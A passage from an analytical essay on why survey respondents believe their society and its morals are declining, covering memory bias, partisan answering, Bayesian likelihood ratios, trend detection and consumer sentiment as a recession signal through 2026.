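They tested a second prediction on 387 other Americans. If faulty memory makes the past look good, people should see no moral decline in periods they cannot remember. Respondents rated people's morality at 5.05 for 40 years before their birth, 5.14 for 20 years before it, 5.13 for the year of their birth, 4.96 for when they were about 20 and 4.27 for 2021. On average, respondents believed moral decline began around the time they were born.

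Anderson (2025), in *Replication of “The Illusion of Moral Decline” by Mastroianni & Gilbert*, reproduced the belief in moral decline by putting one set of the original questions to 86 Americans. They rated people's morality 1.08 points lower in 2025 than in the year they themselves were born, compared with 0.92 points in the original study. Anderson did not repeat the questions about people's own circles.

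Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the decline is an illusion. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline* objects that most of the present-day ratings cover only 2000 to 2015, and that the test for stability was too easy to pass. Mastroianni and Gilbert counted answers as stable if the survey year explained very little of their variation, usually less than 1%. A question about trust passed this test even though the share of Americans who found other people trustworthy fell from about 45% to about 30% over some fifty years.

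Even a 15-point fall in the share can explain less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. If the share drops evenly from 45% to 30%, the variance between years is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The variance of individual yes-or-no answers is about 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234, so the fall explains about 0.8% of it. The percentage is this small because people disagree so much within any one year, so a figure below 1% doesn't mean that nothing changed.

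Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse* (2026), a post on a blog about public opinion, challenges the finding that belief in decline has been constant for 70 years. The 177 surveys behind that finding used more than 70 different questions, so changes in the mix of questions could hide a trend. Answers to one often-repeated question show a clear fall in satisfaction with the country's morals, while answers to another show no clear trend. If the belief has grown stronger, a constant bias in memory cannot be the whole explanation.

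Astral Codex Ten also suggests, as an alternative, that each generation judges the present by the standards it learned when young. Americans born in 1940 learned that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage, and both became much less common in their lifetimes. This would explain why decline seems to start at birth without assuming any error of memory. It fits less well with the studies in which respondents rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were, since churchgoing has little to do with those qualities. The post accepts that the case for an illusion is stronger there.

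Memory could also mislead people without bad news or fading memories. According to *Who Denigrates Today's Youth*, people project their own present traits onto the children of the past. Adults who read a lot remember a childhood full of readers and conclude that children have declined. Adults high in a bad trait such as narcissism were less inclined than others to think that children had become worse in that respect.

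In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tried to correct people's picture of the past. They had 240 people talk with a language model and then predict whether it would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. Half used a model trained only on text from before 1930, and the other half used a current one. The older model reduced participants' belief in moral decline more than the current model did. This suggests that the belief rests partly on ignorance of the past, but participants had no memories of the 1920s to correct. The attitudes of the period may have shocked them, in which case the result fits Astral Codex Ten's point about changing standards as well as it fits a bias in memory.

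### Improvised and partisan answers

According to Our World in Data, the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan thinks much of the pessimism comes from how people respond to surveys. People seldom think about the state of the nation, so they make up an answer on the spot. The question may suggest trouble, since nobody would ask if everything were fine, and recent events weigh too heavily in the answer. Hasty answers alone would be too high as often as too low, so the pessimism has to come from the hint in the question or from recent bad news.

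In the Dutch panel, answers about the country were nearly as stable as answers about people's own lives. They should have been much less stable if people had improvised them. For each extra point a person had given eight weeks earlier, the current rating was 0.58 points higher for the national economy and 0.64 points higher for the person's own finances, with other influences held constant. Duch, Palmer and Anderson (2000), in *Heterogeneity in Perceptions of National Economic Conditions*, also found that Americans' ratings of the national economy vary systematically with information and media use, and not only at random. However, the Dutch panel was older and better educated than the population, and people who follow the news less may improvise more.

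Respondents to the surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected also seem to have thought about their answers. They reported more decline over longer periods, and 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved, although most thought morality in general had declined.

Partisans' answers may be stable until the government changes. Wang (2025), in a Duke University paper on partisan media, cites research showing that political independents' economic sentiment follows national trends fairly closely, while partisans' sentiment shifts when the presidency changes hands. The Dutch panel shows something similar without a change of government. For each extra point of satisfaction with the government at one survey, people's ratings at the next were 0.105 points higher for the national economy and 0.061 points higher for their own finances.

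These patterns do not show whether partisans believe what they say. A Republican who said he was dissatisfied with the country's direction in January 2025 and satisfied in February may have changed his expectations, or he may have given both answers to show which side he was on. Researchers can sometimes separate belief from display by paying people for correct answers. When Mastroianni and Gilbert did this in a supplementary study, participants still perceived moral decline, which suggests that they believed it was real. But the parties do not take opposite sides on moral decline, and the method does not work for satisfaction with the country, because that question has no right answer. Nobody can therefore say how much of the 58-point Republican rise in Gallup's poll was display.

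Party loyalty also cannot explain why a gap exists at all. The president's supporters report more satisfaction with the country, which narrows the gap, while opponents report less, which widens it. If these effects were equal, they would cancel out in the national average. They may not cancel completely, since after the change of president in 2025 almost no Democrats were satisfied with the country, while a sizeable minority of Republicans were still not satisfied. That imbalance would somewhat widen the average gap under presidents of either party.

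### When the personal judgment is the inflated one

The explanations so far mostly place the error in people's judgments of society, but it could lie in their judgments of their own lives. People get used to gradual losses. A family that has given up its holidays and moved somewhere cheaper may say it is satisfied because it now uses a lower standard than it did ten years earlier. People also compare themselves with their neighbours, and they have no reason to feel badly off by comparison if their neighbours are losing ground at the same rate. Personal ratings would then stay level while conditions worsened, and people who said the country was heading in a bad direction would be right.

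Americans' satisfaction with their own lives has stayed steady in Gallup's polls, as the adaptation explanation predicts, but the same would happen if most people's lives had gone reasonably well throughout. More ratings of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Understanding Collective Discontents*, for example, describes it as a puzzle that about three quarters of the Dutch thought society was going the wrong way although 82% were happy with their own lives. Its evidence for high private well-being is people's own ratings of their happiness and finances, which adaptation would distort.

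Mastroianni and Gilbert discuss the same difficulty in judgments of morality. If people in Los Angeles called the traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, it would be a mistake to conclude that traffic had not increased. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore rely on specific questions, such as whether the respondent has let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. Surveys of personal life could likewise ask whether people have put off seeing a doctor or how often they see friends, instead of how satisfied they are.

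Specific questions do not solve the whole problem, because people change their behaviour as well as their standards. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a survey in which 34% of Americans in the 1960s, and 37% more recently, said there was somewhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. Over the same period, recorded violent crime rose to about two and a half times its earlier rate, though better recording by the police may account for part of the rise. The post suggests that many people moved to the suburbs, where they felt as safe as they once had in the city. Each of them could have been right about their own neighbourhood, but the survey results did not reflect the rise in crime or people's efforts to avoid it.

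Personal judgments do respond to sudden changes. In the Dutch panel, pay rises and job losses changed people's ratings of their finances within four months, and in 2020 most people in the Ipsos survey said the year had been bad for their family. Neither finding shows how these judgments respond to ten years of slow change. A proper test would follow the same people for many years and compare their ratings with records of their income, health and working hours. Questions about change may also help, since people whose standards have dropped can still notice that they have less than last year. The Federal Reserve's survey already includes such a question.

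Adaptation could explain at most part of the gap. Even if people's ratings of their own lives are inflated, that would not account for false beliefs about society, such as Americans' mistaken beliefs about the yearly change in crime. The explanation is most plausible for slow changes that affect nearly everyone at once, because people then have no fixed standard for comparison, either in their memories or in their neighbours' lives.

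### Causes of the gap and causes of its movement

An explanation of the gap has to involve something that lasts for decades and affects the two judgments differently. The difference between first-hand and second-hand knowledge meets both conditions. The Dutch studies show that personal ratings respond mostly to experience while national ratings respond to news, which explains why the two can differ. A lasting tilt towards bad news would then explain why ratings of society are usually lower. People also tend to overestimate others' troubles, which probably adds to the gap on questions about other people's lives, and faulty memory probably adds to it on questions about change.

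None of these causes can be equally strong in every country and period. Americans in 1959 read newspapers and presumably forgot bad events as fast as they do now, yet they rated the nation as highly as their own lives. Chinese participants also show little or no gap. If bad news is the main reason for the American gap, the news or Americans' use of it should have become more negative after the early 1960s. Studies that cover a few months or years cannot show whether this happened.

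Short-term changes in news, the economy and the presidency explain why the gap changes over time. Our World in Data shows the economy's effect using surveys from the European Union between 1995 and 2015. Expectations for the national economy fell around recessions, while expectations for people's own jobs barely moved, with about 60% expecting no change and 20% an improvement. Partisan answering is another short-term influence. It moves each party's ratings by tens of points, but these shifts mostly cancel out in the national average.

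Adaptation could both keep personal ratings too high and hold them steady while societal ratings rise and fall. It is the least tested of the five explanations because testing it requires records of people's circumstances that most opinion surveys do not collect.

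## What would make a belief in decline informative

If bad news, faulty memory and party loyalty lead people to say their society is declining even when it is not, the complaint will be common in healthy countries as well as declining ones. It can still be evidence of decline if it is more common in declining countries. How much more common it is there determines its diagnostic value, or how much it should change our estimate that a society is declining.

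### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if society is declining divided by its probability if society is not. Doctors use the same ratio to compare how often a test result occurs in people with and without a disease. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a result with a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value.

Bayes' rule combines the ratio with the prior, which is the probability that an observer gave to decline beforehand. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

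odds of decline afterwards = odds of decline beforehand × likelihood ratio

This follows from the ordinary form of the rule. For decline *D* and an observation *E*,

P(*D* | *E*) = P(*E* | *D*) × P(*D*) ÷ P(*E*)

P(not *D* | *E*) = P(*E* | not *D*) × P(not *D*) ÷ P(*E*)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(*E*) and leaves the odds form.

Suppose that 65% of people say the country is declining in ordinary times and 75% say so during a real decline. One person saying so has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.15. An observer who thought decline 10% likely starts with odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.15 gives odds of 0.128, which is a probability of about 11%.

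A person who denies that the country is declining gives the observer slightly more information than one who believes it is, because denial is the rarer answer whether or not there is a decline. In ordinary times 35% of people deny it, and during a decline 25% do, so the likelihood ratio is 0.71 and the observer's estimated probability of decline falls from 10% to about 7%.

The diagnostic value of complaints about decline is different from their accuracy. If 20% of people complained in ordinary times and 60% during a decline, two in five would fail to notice the decline, but a complaint would still be three times as likely during a decline as in ordinary times. If 90% complained in both cases, nearly everyone would be right during a decline, but their complaints would provide no evidence of it.

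The conclusion also depends on the prior. For a disease, doctors can start from the base rate, the share of people who have it. *Likelihood ratios*, a tutorial for clinicians, gives the example of a form of glaucoma that affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise a prior of 2.5% to about 20%, and a prior of 40% to 87%. National decline has no agreed base rate, because people disagree about which countries have declined. Two observers can therefore accept the same survey result and likelihood ratio and still reach very different conclusions.

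### The national share as the signal

Pollsters measure the share of a whole population that complains, which can be far more informative than one person's answer. Suppose, again as an invented example, that this share averages 65% in ordinary years and would average 73% in decline. In both cases it varies around its average with a standard deviation of 4 points, following a normal curve. For a reading of *x*%, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

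[(*x* − 65)² − (*x* − 73)²] ÷ (2 × 4²) = (*x* − 69) ÷ 2

A reading of 73% gives a logarithm of 2 and so a ratio of *e*², or about 7.4.

| Share saying the country is declining | Likelihood ratio | Probability of decline, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 69% | 1 | 10% |
| 71% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 73% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 77% | 55 | 86% |

If nearly two thirds of the public says the country is declining, but an even larger share would say so during an actual decline, the poll is evidence that the country is not declining. To draw this conclusion, an observer has to know what share of people in that country usually give that answer to that question.

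A warning system needs a threshold reading. If the threshold is 73%, the alarm will go off in half of the years of decline and, falsely, in about 2.3% of ordinary years. Among 1,000 years of which 100 are years of decline, that means 50 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so an alarm is right about 71% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 are years of decline, there are 5 true alarms and about 23 false ones, and an alarm is right only 18% of the time. The public is equally perceptive in both cases, but alarms are less reliable in the second because decline is rarer.

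Over 20 ordinary years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37% if each year's reading is independent of the others. Lowering the trigger to 69% would catch 84% of the years of decline, but it would also cause a false alarm in 16% of ordinary years. The better trigger depends on how harmful a missed decline is compared with a false alarm. If missing a decline is nine times as harmful as acting on a false alarm, it is worth acting whenever the probability of decline exceeds 10%.

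### Why slow decline is hard to see

A slow decline might raise the share by only a fraction of a point each year. To detect it, analysts fit a straight line through the yearly readings and compare its slope with the slope's standard error, which measures how much chance alone would make the slope vary. With *n* annual surveys and independent yearly noise of standard deviation *σ*,

standard error of the slope = *σ* × √(12 ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))) ≈ *σ* × √12 ÷ *n*^1.5

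Suppose that the noise is 4 points and the share really rises by 0.3 points a year. After ten annual surveys, the standard error of the estimated trend is 0.44 points a year, larger than the rise itself. After 20 surveys it is 0.155, so the yearly rise is 1.9 standard errors. One more survey takes it past two, the usual threshold for calling a trend real, after the share has risen by about six points over two decades.

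Even then, chance would leave the estimated slope short of the threshold about half the time. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how many years of monthly ozone and radiation measurements scientists need for a 90% chance of detecting a trend. Adapted to annual surveys, their formula is

*n* ≈ (3.3 × √12 × *σ* ÷ drift)^(2/3)

and gives about 29 surveys for the same drift.

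Both figures assume that one year's noise is unrelated to the next year's. Recessions and presidencies last several years, so survey answers probably stay high or low for several years too, and these runs look like trends. Weatherhead and colleagues show that a correlation of φ between neighbouring readings multiplies the wait by the cube root of (1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ). With a correlation of 0.5, the wait for two standard errors grows from about 20 surveys to about 30, and the wait for a 90% chance from 29 to about 41. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) describes the same effect as a shortening of the record. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 surveys contain about as much information on a trend as 10 independent ones spread over the same period.

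Weatherhead and colleagues found that changing instruments partway through a series can lengthen the time needed to detect a trend by half or more. Switching a poll from telephone to online interviews creates the same problem. Americans' answers about the country also swing by far more than 4 points. With noise of 12 points, a drift of 0.3 points a year would take about 43 annual surveys to reach two standard errors.

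In *Of power and despair in cetacean conservation*, Authier, Galatius and colleagues (2020) recall a warning from the 1990s that if governments waited for a statistically significant decline in the vaquita, a small porpoise in the Gulf of California, it "would probably go extinct first". By 2020 fewer than 30 were left, although the paper does not attribute the loss to statistics alone. Between 1997 and 2015 researchers had produced only three population estimates, all very imprecise.

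Some marine mammal experts have proposed accepting trends at the 20% significance level instead of the usual 5%. In the survey example, that would shorten the wait from about 20 surveys to about 15, but one stable series in five would appear to have a trend, up or down.

### Why large samples do not cure shared errors

Interviewing more people reduces only the error that comes from choosing respondents at random. If the true share is 65%, that error is about 1.5 points with 1,000 respondents and about 0.15 points with 100,000. In the invented example, most of the 4-point yearly swing comes from wars, scandals, prices and other things that move many people's answers in the same direction. Interviewing 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would therefore reduce the swing only to 3.7 points. A reading of 73% would then have a likelihood ratio of about 10 instead of 7.4, and would raise the 10% prior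 to 53% instead of 45%.

An observer who ignored these shared swings would be far too confident. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that when several checks on the same answer have independent errors, each check multiplies the odds in turn. If the observer treated 1,000 respondents as 1,000 independent checks, a poll reading of 73% would have a likelihood ratio of over two million.

If every pair of respondents has the same correlation *r*, a sample of *m* people is as informative as *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones, which can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. The shared swings in the example correspond to a correlation of only about 0.006, yet no sample would be more informative than about 166 independent people.

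People's errors can be related even if they don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never meet may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of interpreting it. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that, as such a jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty.

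Much of the evidence that people share when judging their country comes from the news. Suppose, as another invented example, that people repeat what they see in the news, and that the news depicts decline in 80% of declining years and 30% of ordinary ones. A gloomy public then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or 2.7, which raises a 10% prior probability of decline to 23%. Interviewing the entire population would not change this result, because everyone would be repeating the same news.

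This problem is smaller for people's reports about their own lives. When a thousand people describe their household finances, each describes a different household, and in the Dutch studies, news did not change these answers. Their average therefore contains more independent information than a thousand opinions about the national economy, though it leaves out anything that happens outside the home.

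A group's average can also be more accurate than its members' individual judgments and still be far off. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. The South Koreans who guessed how many of their compatriots were happy could be a wise crowd by that standard, since averaging removes the scatter in their guesses, but their average was 66 points too low.

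Large surveys can also go wrong because of who answers them. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official records of COVID-19 vaccination. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. Its April estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. An Axios-Ipsos survey of about 1,000 carefully recruited people stayed much closer to the records.

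Even a very small relationship between people's views and whether they respond can make a large survey much less informative. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. Across the states, the average correlation between voting for Donald Trump and being in the sample was −0.0044. For estimating Trump's vote, the 4,222 Texan respondents were as informative as a random sample of at most 19 people. These figures are from before weighting, which removed most of the error. But the weights used the election result, and a survey about national decline has no comparable result to use.

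### Levels, changes, named complaints and disagreements

A single poll result, such as 65% of respondents saying that the country is on the wrong track, depends on the state of the country, but also on the wording of the question, the habits of journalists and the kind of people who answer surveys. The result is informative about decline only when compared with answers to the same question in ordinary years. If the country was already declining when the record began, the baseline already reflects that decline.

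Subtracting one year's survey result from another's removes any bias that is the same in both years. If the news always adds ten points to the share of gloomy answers, those points cancel out. Chooi used this principle to correct the 2024 survey with the average bias from 2016, which reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had changed little in eight years.

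Biases can change, though. In the Facebook survey the error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that the measure of bias they used does not help to judge whether a survey can track trends. The general point is right, since a large but steady bias does not distort a trend. But researchers cannot directly check whether a bias is steady without outside records.

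Comparing two years also combines the noise in both readings. In the example, the difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a rise of 8 points since last year has a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, even assuming any decline began between the two surveys. A reading 8 points above a well-established long-run average has a ratio of 7.4. A long series is therefore useful even to someone interested only in the latest change.

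The survey pattern that would indicate a decline depends on the question. If pollsters ask how good things are, a steady decline should lower the ratings year after year. If they ask whether things are getting worse, a steady decline should produce a high but level share of people who say yes. A rising share would mean that the decline was speeding up, or that more people had noticed it or heard about it.

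Complaints about something specific can be more informative than complaints about the country. If 5% of people complain of court delays when courts work normally and 15% do when delays grow, one such complaint has a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 1.15 for the general complaint. An analyst can also check it against court records. But it is only weak evidence about whether the country as a whole is declining. An analyst who watches 20 unrelated complaints, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong.

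Answers about specific subjects can be slow to change, however. In the surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, only 50% of respondents said the treatment of gay people had improved. Given how much attitudes to gay people changed in those years, Astral Codex Ten concludes that even a large change may take more than a decade to show up in such answers. Complaints about a specific subject may therefore rarely be false alarms but still come late.

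Disagreement between groups helps to show where an opinion comes from. Suppose that in ordinary times 90% of the president's opponents and 30% of supporters say the country is declining, and that during a real decline these figures rise to 95% and 50%. The decline makes an opponent 1.06 times as likely to complain and a supporter 1.67 times as likely. Supporters who start to complain are admitting something against their party's interest, so their answers are worth tracking separately. If the two parties swap opinions when the presidency changes hands, their disagreement is evidence about party loyalty rather than the country.

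Groups may also disagree because some know more. If teachers notice that students' reading has become worse before other people do, and teachers in different regions agree, their answers deserve more weight than a national average, in which people who have not been inside a school for years outnumber teachers.

### Could a constant belief in decline be correct?

In the surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, Americans have reported moral decline at about the same rate since 1949. That steady rate doesn't show the belief is false, because if morality had declined every year, a public that noticed would also have reported decline every year.

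A belief in decline could be true without being informative. If people would have given the same answers in years without decline, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their answers are no evidence that decline is happening.

Ratings of the present can help test a belief in decline, because a steady decline adds up over decades. In one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies, Americans rated people's morality at 4.91 for 2000 and 4.39 for 2020 on a seven-point scale, a fall of 0.026 points a year. At that pace, morality would have fallen by 1.8 points between 1949 and 2019. If people's standards had stayed the same, their ratings of the present in surveys across that period should show a drop of that size.

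The 107 questions about the present that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected only partly test the belief in decline. Most of them cover about 15 years, over which a fall at the pace people reported would be 0.4 points. Assuming individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the survey year would then explain about 0.9% of the variation in answers. It actually explained less than 0.3% on average, which counts against a decline as fast as people believe. If the decline were half as fast, the year would explain only about 0.2%, so this test could not rule it out.

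People's standards may also have fallen along with their behaviour, which would keep the ratings level. Records of what people do avoid this problem. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite research on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. Cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017, although most people believe that it fell. The game tests one kind of behaviour among strangers in a laboratory, so the results are better evidence about cooperativeness than about morality in general.

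Stable outcomes can also be misleading if a society is working harder to maintain them. Astral Codex Ten points out that American incarceration is three to four times as high as in the 1960s, so prisons may be holding down a crime rate that would otherwise have risen further. Stable crime figures would then hide an increase in people's tendency to commit crime. To test for this, researchers would have to record the effort as well as the outcome, such as the number of prisoners alongside the number of crimes.

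Comparing generations can distinguish a constant decline from one confined to certain periods. If morality had fallen mainly in the 1970s, people who lived through that decade should report a faster yearly decline than those born later. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that older people report more total decline but the same amount per year of life. This fits a constant decline and a bias that works the same way at every age equally well.

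Comparisons between countries offer a better test, because countries have had different histories. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 58 questions about moral change that pollsters had asked about 354,000 people in 59 other nations, and a majority reported decline on 86% of the questions. Either morality fell nearly everywhere, or people report decline whatever has happened in their country. If the belief responds to real conditions, it should be weaker where specific behaviour has measurably improved than where it has worsened. The size of that difference would give an estimate of the likelihood ratio.

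## Studies of whether societal judgments track or predict events

A few researchers have compared people's judgments of society with later events or independent measurements. Most of them have studied the American economy, because the University of Michigan has surveyed households about it since the early 1950s and the government publishes economic figures to compare with the answers. There are fewer studies of corruption, unrest and voting, and they have less data.

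### National expectations and the president's popularity

The Michigan survey collects personal and societal judgments in the same interview. Respondents say whether their family is better or worse off than a year ago and what they expect a year from now. They also compare business conditions in the country with those of a year ago, and say whether they expect good times or periods of widespread unemployment over the next five years. MacKuen, Erikson and Stimson (1992), in *Peasants or Bankers?*, used quarterly averages of these four answers from 1954 to 1988 to explain presidential approval. In the title, "peasants" are people who judge a government by their own finances, and "bankers" are those who judge it by the country's prospects.

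Americans' approval of the president followed their expectations for the country more closely than their own finances. People's reports of their own recent finances predicted approval well on their own, but not once the model also included views of recent business conditions in the country. When five-year expectations for the country were added, no other answer was a statistically significant predictor. In a further analysis of how unexpected changes in each series affected the others, national expectations accounted for 58% of the variance in approval and personal finances for 15%.

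These shares make the practical gain look larger than it is. Approval in one quarter depends mostly on approval in the previous quarter, so every version of the model fits closely. The version with personal finances explained 93.2% of the variation, and the version with national expectations explained 94.5%, leaving about a fifth less unexplained.

Presidential approval is an opinion, so these results show that beliefs about the country shape people's politics, whether or not those beliefs are right. MacKuen and colleagues also found some evidence that the beliefs were well informed. Five-year expectations rose and fell with the government's index of leading indicators, which tend to change before the economy does. Approval followed the next quarter's unemployment and inflation more closely than the current quarter's. When expectations were wrong in one quarter, the next quarter's error was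 as likely to be in the opposite direction as in the same one.

People seem to have formed their expectations about the economy from the news. When MacKuen and colleagues added the balance of good and bad economic news that respondents remembered hearing to their model, the direct link between leading indicators and expectations disappeared. People's own finances had no detectable effect on what they expected for the country. On this account, the public is right when professional forecasters are right, and polls add almost no information to the forecasts.

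### Consumer expectations before recessions

In *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting Unemployment in the USA*, Blanchflower and Bryson think that the public knows things forecasters miss, because people notice what is happening to their own work and to those around them, and surveys combine these observations. They compared expectations indices from the University of Michigan and the Conference Board, a business research group, with the six recessions that the National Bureau of Economic Research has dated since 1978. They report that the indices predicted all six, 6 to 18 months ahead, and propose a ten-point fall as a warning sign.

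Each index combines two questions about the country with one about the respondent's family. Michigan also asks a question about the country alone, whether there will be more unemployment in twelve months. The table, calculated from Blanchflower and Bryson's figures, shows how far each measure had moved by the time the recession began.

| Start of recession | Fall in Michigan expectations index | Share expecting more unemployment |
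|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 17.6 points | 34% to 54% |
| July 1981 | 6.1 points | 24% to 36% |
| July 1990 | 13.3 points | 26% to 37% |
| March 2001 | 22.0 points | 23% to 50% |
| December 2007 | 21.4 points | 27% to 47% |
| February 2020 | None | 21% to 23% |
| No recession (March 2022) | 24.1 points | 14% to 26% |

The Michigan index met the ten-point rule before four of the six recessions. Its fall before July 1981 was too small, and in 2020 it peaked in the month the recession began, as one would expect of a recession caused by a pandemic. The unemployment question did slightly better, with a rise of at least ten points before five of the six.

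Blanchflower and Bryson looked for falls before known recessions, so their results don't show how often a fall came without a recession. The Michigan index also fell by more than ten points after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and during the dispute over the federal debt ceiling in 2011, and no recession began within two years of either. Counting the fall in 2021, there have been at least three false alarms and four correct warnings, so a ten-point fall was followed by a recession at most four times in seven. Such a fall is still a useful signal, because a recession has begun only about once every seven years.

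Blanchflower and Bryson's best evidence that people draw on first-hand knowledge comes from the eight largest states. In 2007 the Conference Board's index fell by 64 points in Florida, where bad mortgage debt did damage first, compared with 18 points in the country as a whole. After adjusting for the state, the year and the earlier unemployment rate, they found that when expectations in the eight states were ten points lower, unemployment a year later was about half a percentage point higher. National news reaches every state, so it cannot easily explain why Floridians became so much gloomier than other Americans, though local news could.

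Pessimism might also help cause a recession if worried households spend less. Blanchflower and Bryson cite research that treated mass shootings as shocks to public confidence and found that the resulting loss of confidence affected the business cycle. In that case, a survey could predict a downturn even if the people answering it had no special knowledge.

### The warning of 2021

Blanchflower and Bryson's *The Economics of Walking About and Predicting US Downturns* concluded in autumn 2021 that the United States was entering a recession, although employment and wages were growing. In VoxEU's *Expectations data indicate US entering recession about now*, they conceded that the data might be "giving a false steer", but warned that people had ignored similar falls in such data in 2007, with serious consequences. In 2022 their equation forecast that unemployment would rise from 3.8% in February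 2022 to 5.8% in February 2023.

The actual rate in February 2023 was 3.6%. Output dipped slightly in early 2022, but the NBER identified no recession in either year, so the warning was wrong.

The equation had looked reliable because Blanchflower and Bryson tested it on the same data they had used to build it, which included two recessions. It gave an unemployment rate of 5.4% for February 2002, when the actual rate was 5.7%, and 6.2% for November 2008, when the actual rate was 6.8%. The forecast for 2023 was its first test on new data. In the equation, unemployment also tends to return to its long-run average. Even if both indices had been as high in February 2022 as they were in February 2020, it would have predicted a rise to 4.4%, so more than a quarter of the forecast increase did not come from public gloom.

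Inflation, then at its highest in decades, probably explains much of the gloom. The unemployment question was less misleading this time. The share expecting more unemployment rose by 12 points, enough to trigger a warning, but it reached only 26%, well below the 36% to 54% at the start of the five recessions before 2020. An analyst who looked at the level as well as the change would have been less alarmed.

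### Record-low sentiment and steady spending

The gap between mood and economic output reopened in 2026 and was larger than before. Michigan's overall sentiment index fell to 44.8, its lowest ever, while the war with Iran pushed up gasoline prices, according to the Miami Herald's *US consumer sentiment plumbs record lows in May; inflation expectations increase* (2026). The index had averaged 78 over the previous 20 years, according to The Fiscal Times' *Consumer Sentiment Crashes to Record Low as Gas Prices Soar* (2026). It was lower than at any point in the 2008 recession or the 2020 lockdowns.

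Americans as a whole kept spending. Gulf Times' *US economy roars ahead in Q3; inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026 and the economy at 4.3%, its fastest pace in three years. New claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low. Spending growth slowed in October, when spending rose by 0.3% but was flat after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

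The 2022 equation does no better on these data than it did in 2023. *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers, 2026) gives an expectations index of 50.3 for October 2025. With that reading and an unemployment rate of about 4.4%, the version of the equation based on Michigan's index predicts unemployment of about 6.7% a year later, which is hard to reconcile with so few new claims for unemployment benefits.

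Part of the fall in sentiment may come from Michigan's move from telephone to online interviews in 2024, since people tend to give gloomier answers online. But in Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn adjusts for this and still finds sentiment fairly low. Gallup's measure of economic confidence also closely followed Michigan's during Donald Trump's second term, according to Econbrowser's *U.Mich Sentiment, Gallup Confidence Plunge* (2026), so a fault in one survey cannot explain the whole decline.

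A better explanation is that surveys count people while spending statistics count dollars. Higher-income households accounted for most of the growth in spending, Gulf Times reports. In October, sentiment dropped steeply among lower-income consumers and people with small stock portfolios, according to the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers. Suppose the richest fifth of households do 40% of all spending and increase theirs by 8%, while everyone else cuts back by 1%. Total spending rises by 2.6%, although four households in five are spending less. A survey of these households would describe most of them correctly but fail to forecast total spending.

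The public was also right about prices, which rose by 3.8% in the year to October. In early December the index recovered to 55.7 because people expected the economy to improve, although their ratings of their current personal finances edged down, according to Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026). Party loyalty may have contributed to this split between societal and personal judgments, since Econbrowser shows Republicans' expectations moving in the opposite direction to those of Democrats and independents after the midterm elections. MacKuen and colleagues found no sign in data from 1954 to 1988 that the president's popularity affected people's economic judgments, but this may no longer hold.

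The literature review in *An Artificial Trend Index for Private Consumption Using Google Trends* (2025) cites earlier research on the euro area and the United States in which confidence surveys helped to forecast consumption only in certain periods. It also describes an American indicator built from Google searches that predicted consumption better than either the Michigan or the Conference Board index. People's searches may be a better guide to what they will buy than their opinions of the economy.

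Sentiment was a better indicator of the election results. ABC News' *Consumer sentiment nears all-time low ahead of midterms* (2026) reported eleven days before the vote that Michigan's October reading was the second lowest in the survey's 74 years. The Republicans then lost both houses of Congress. This is only one case, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

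### Corruption in Indonesian villages

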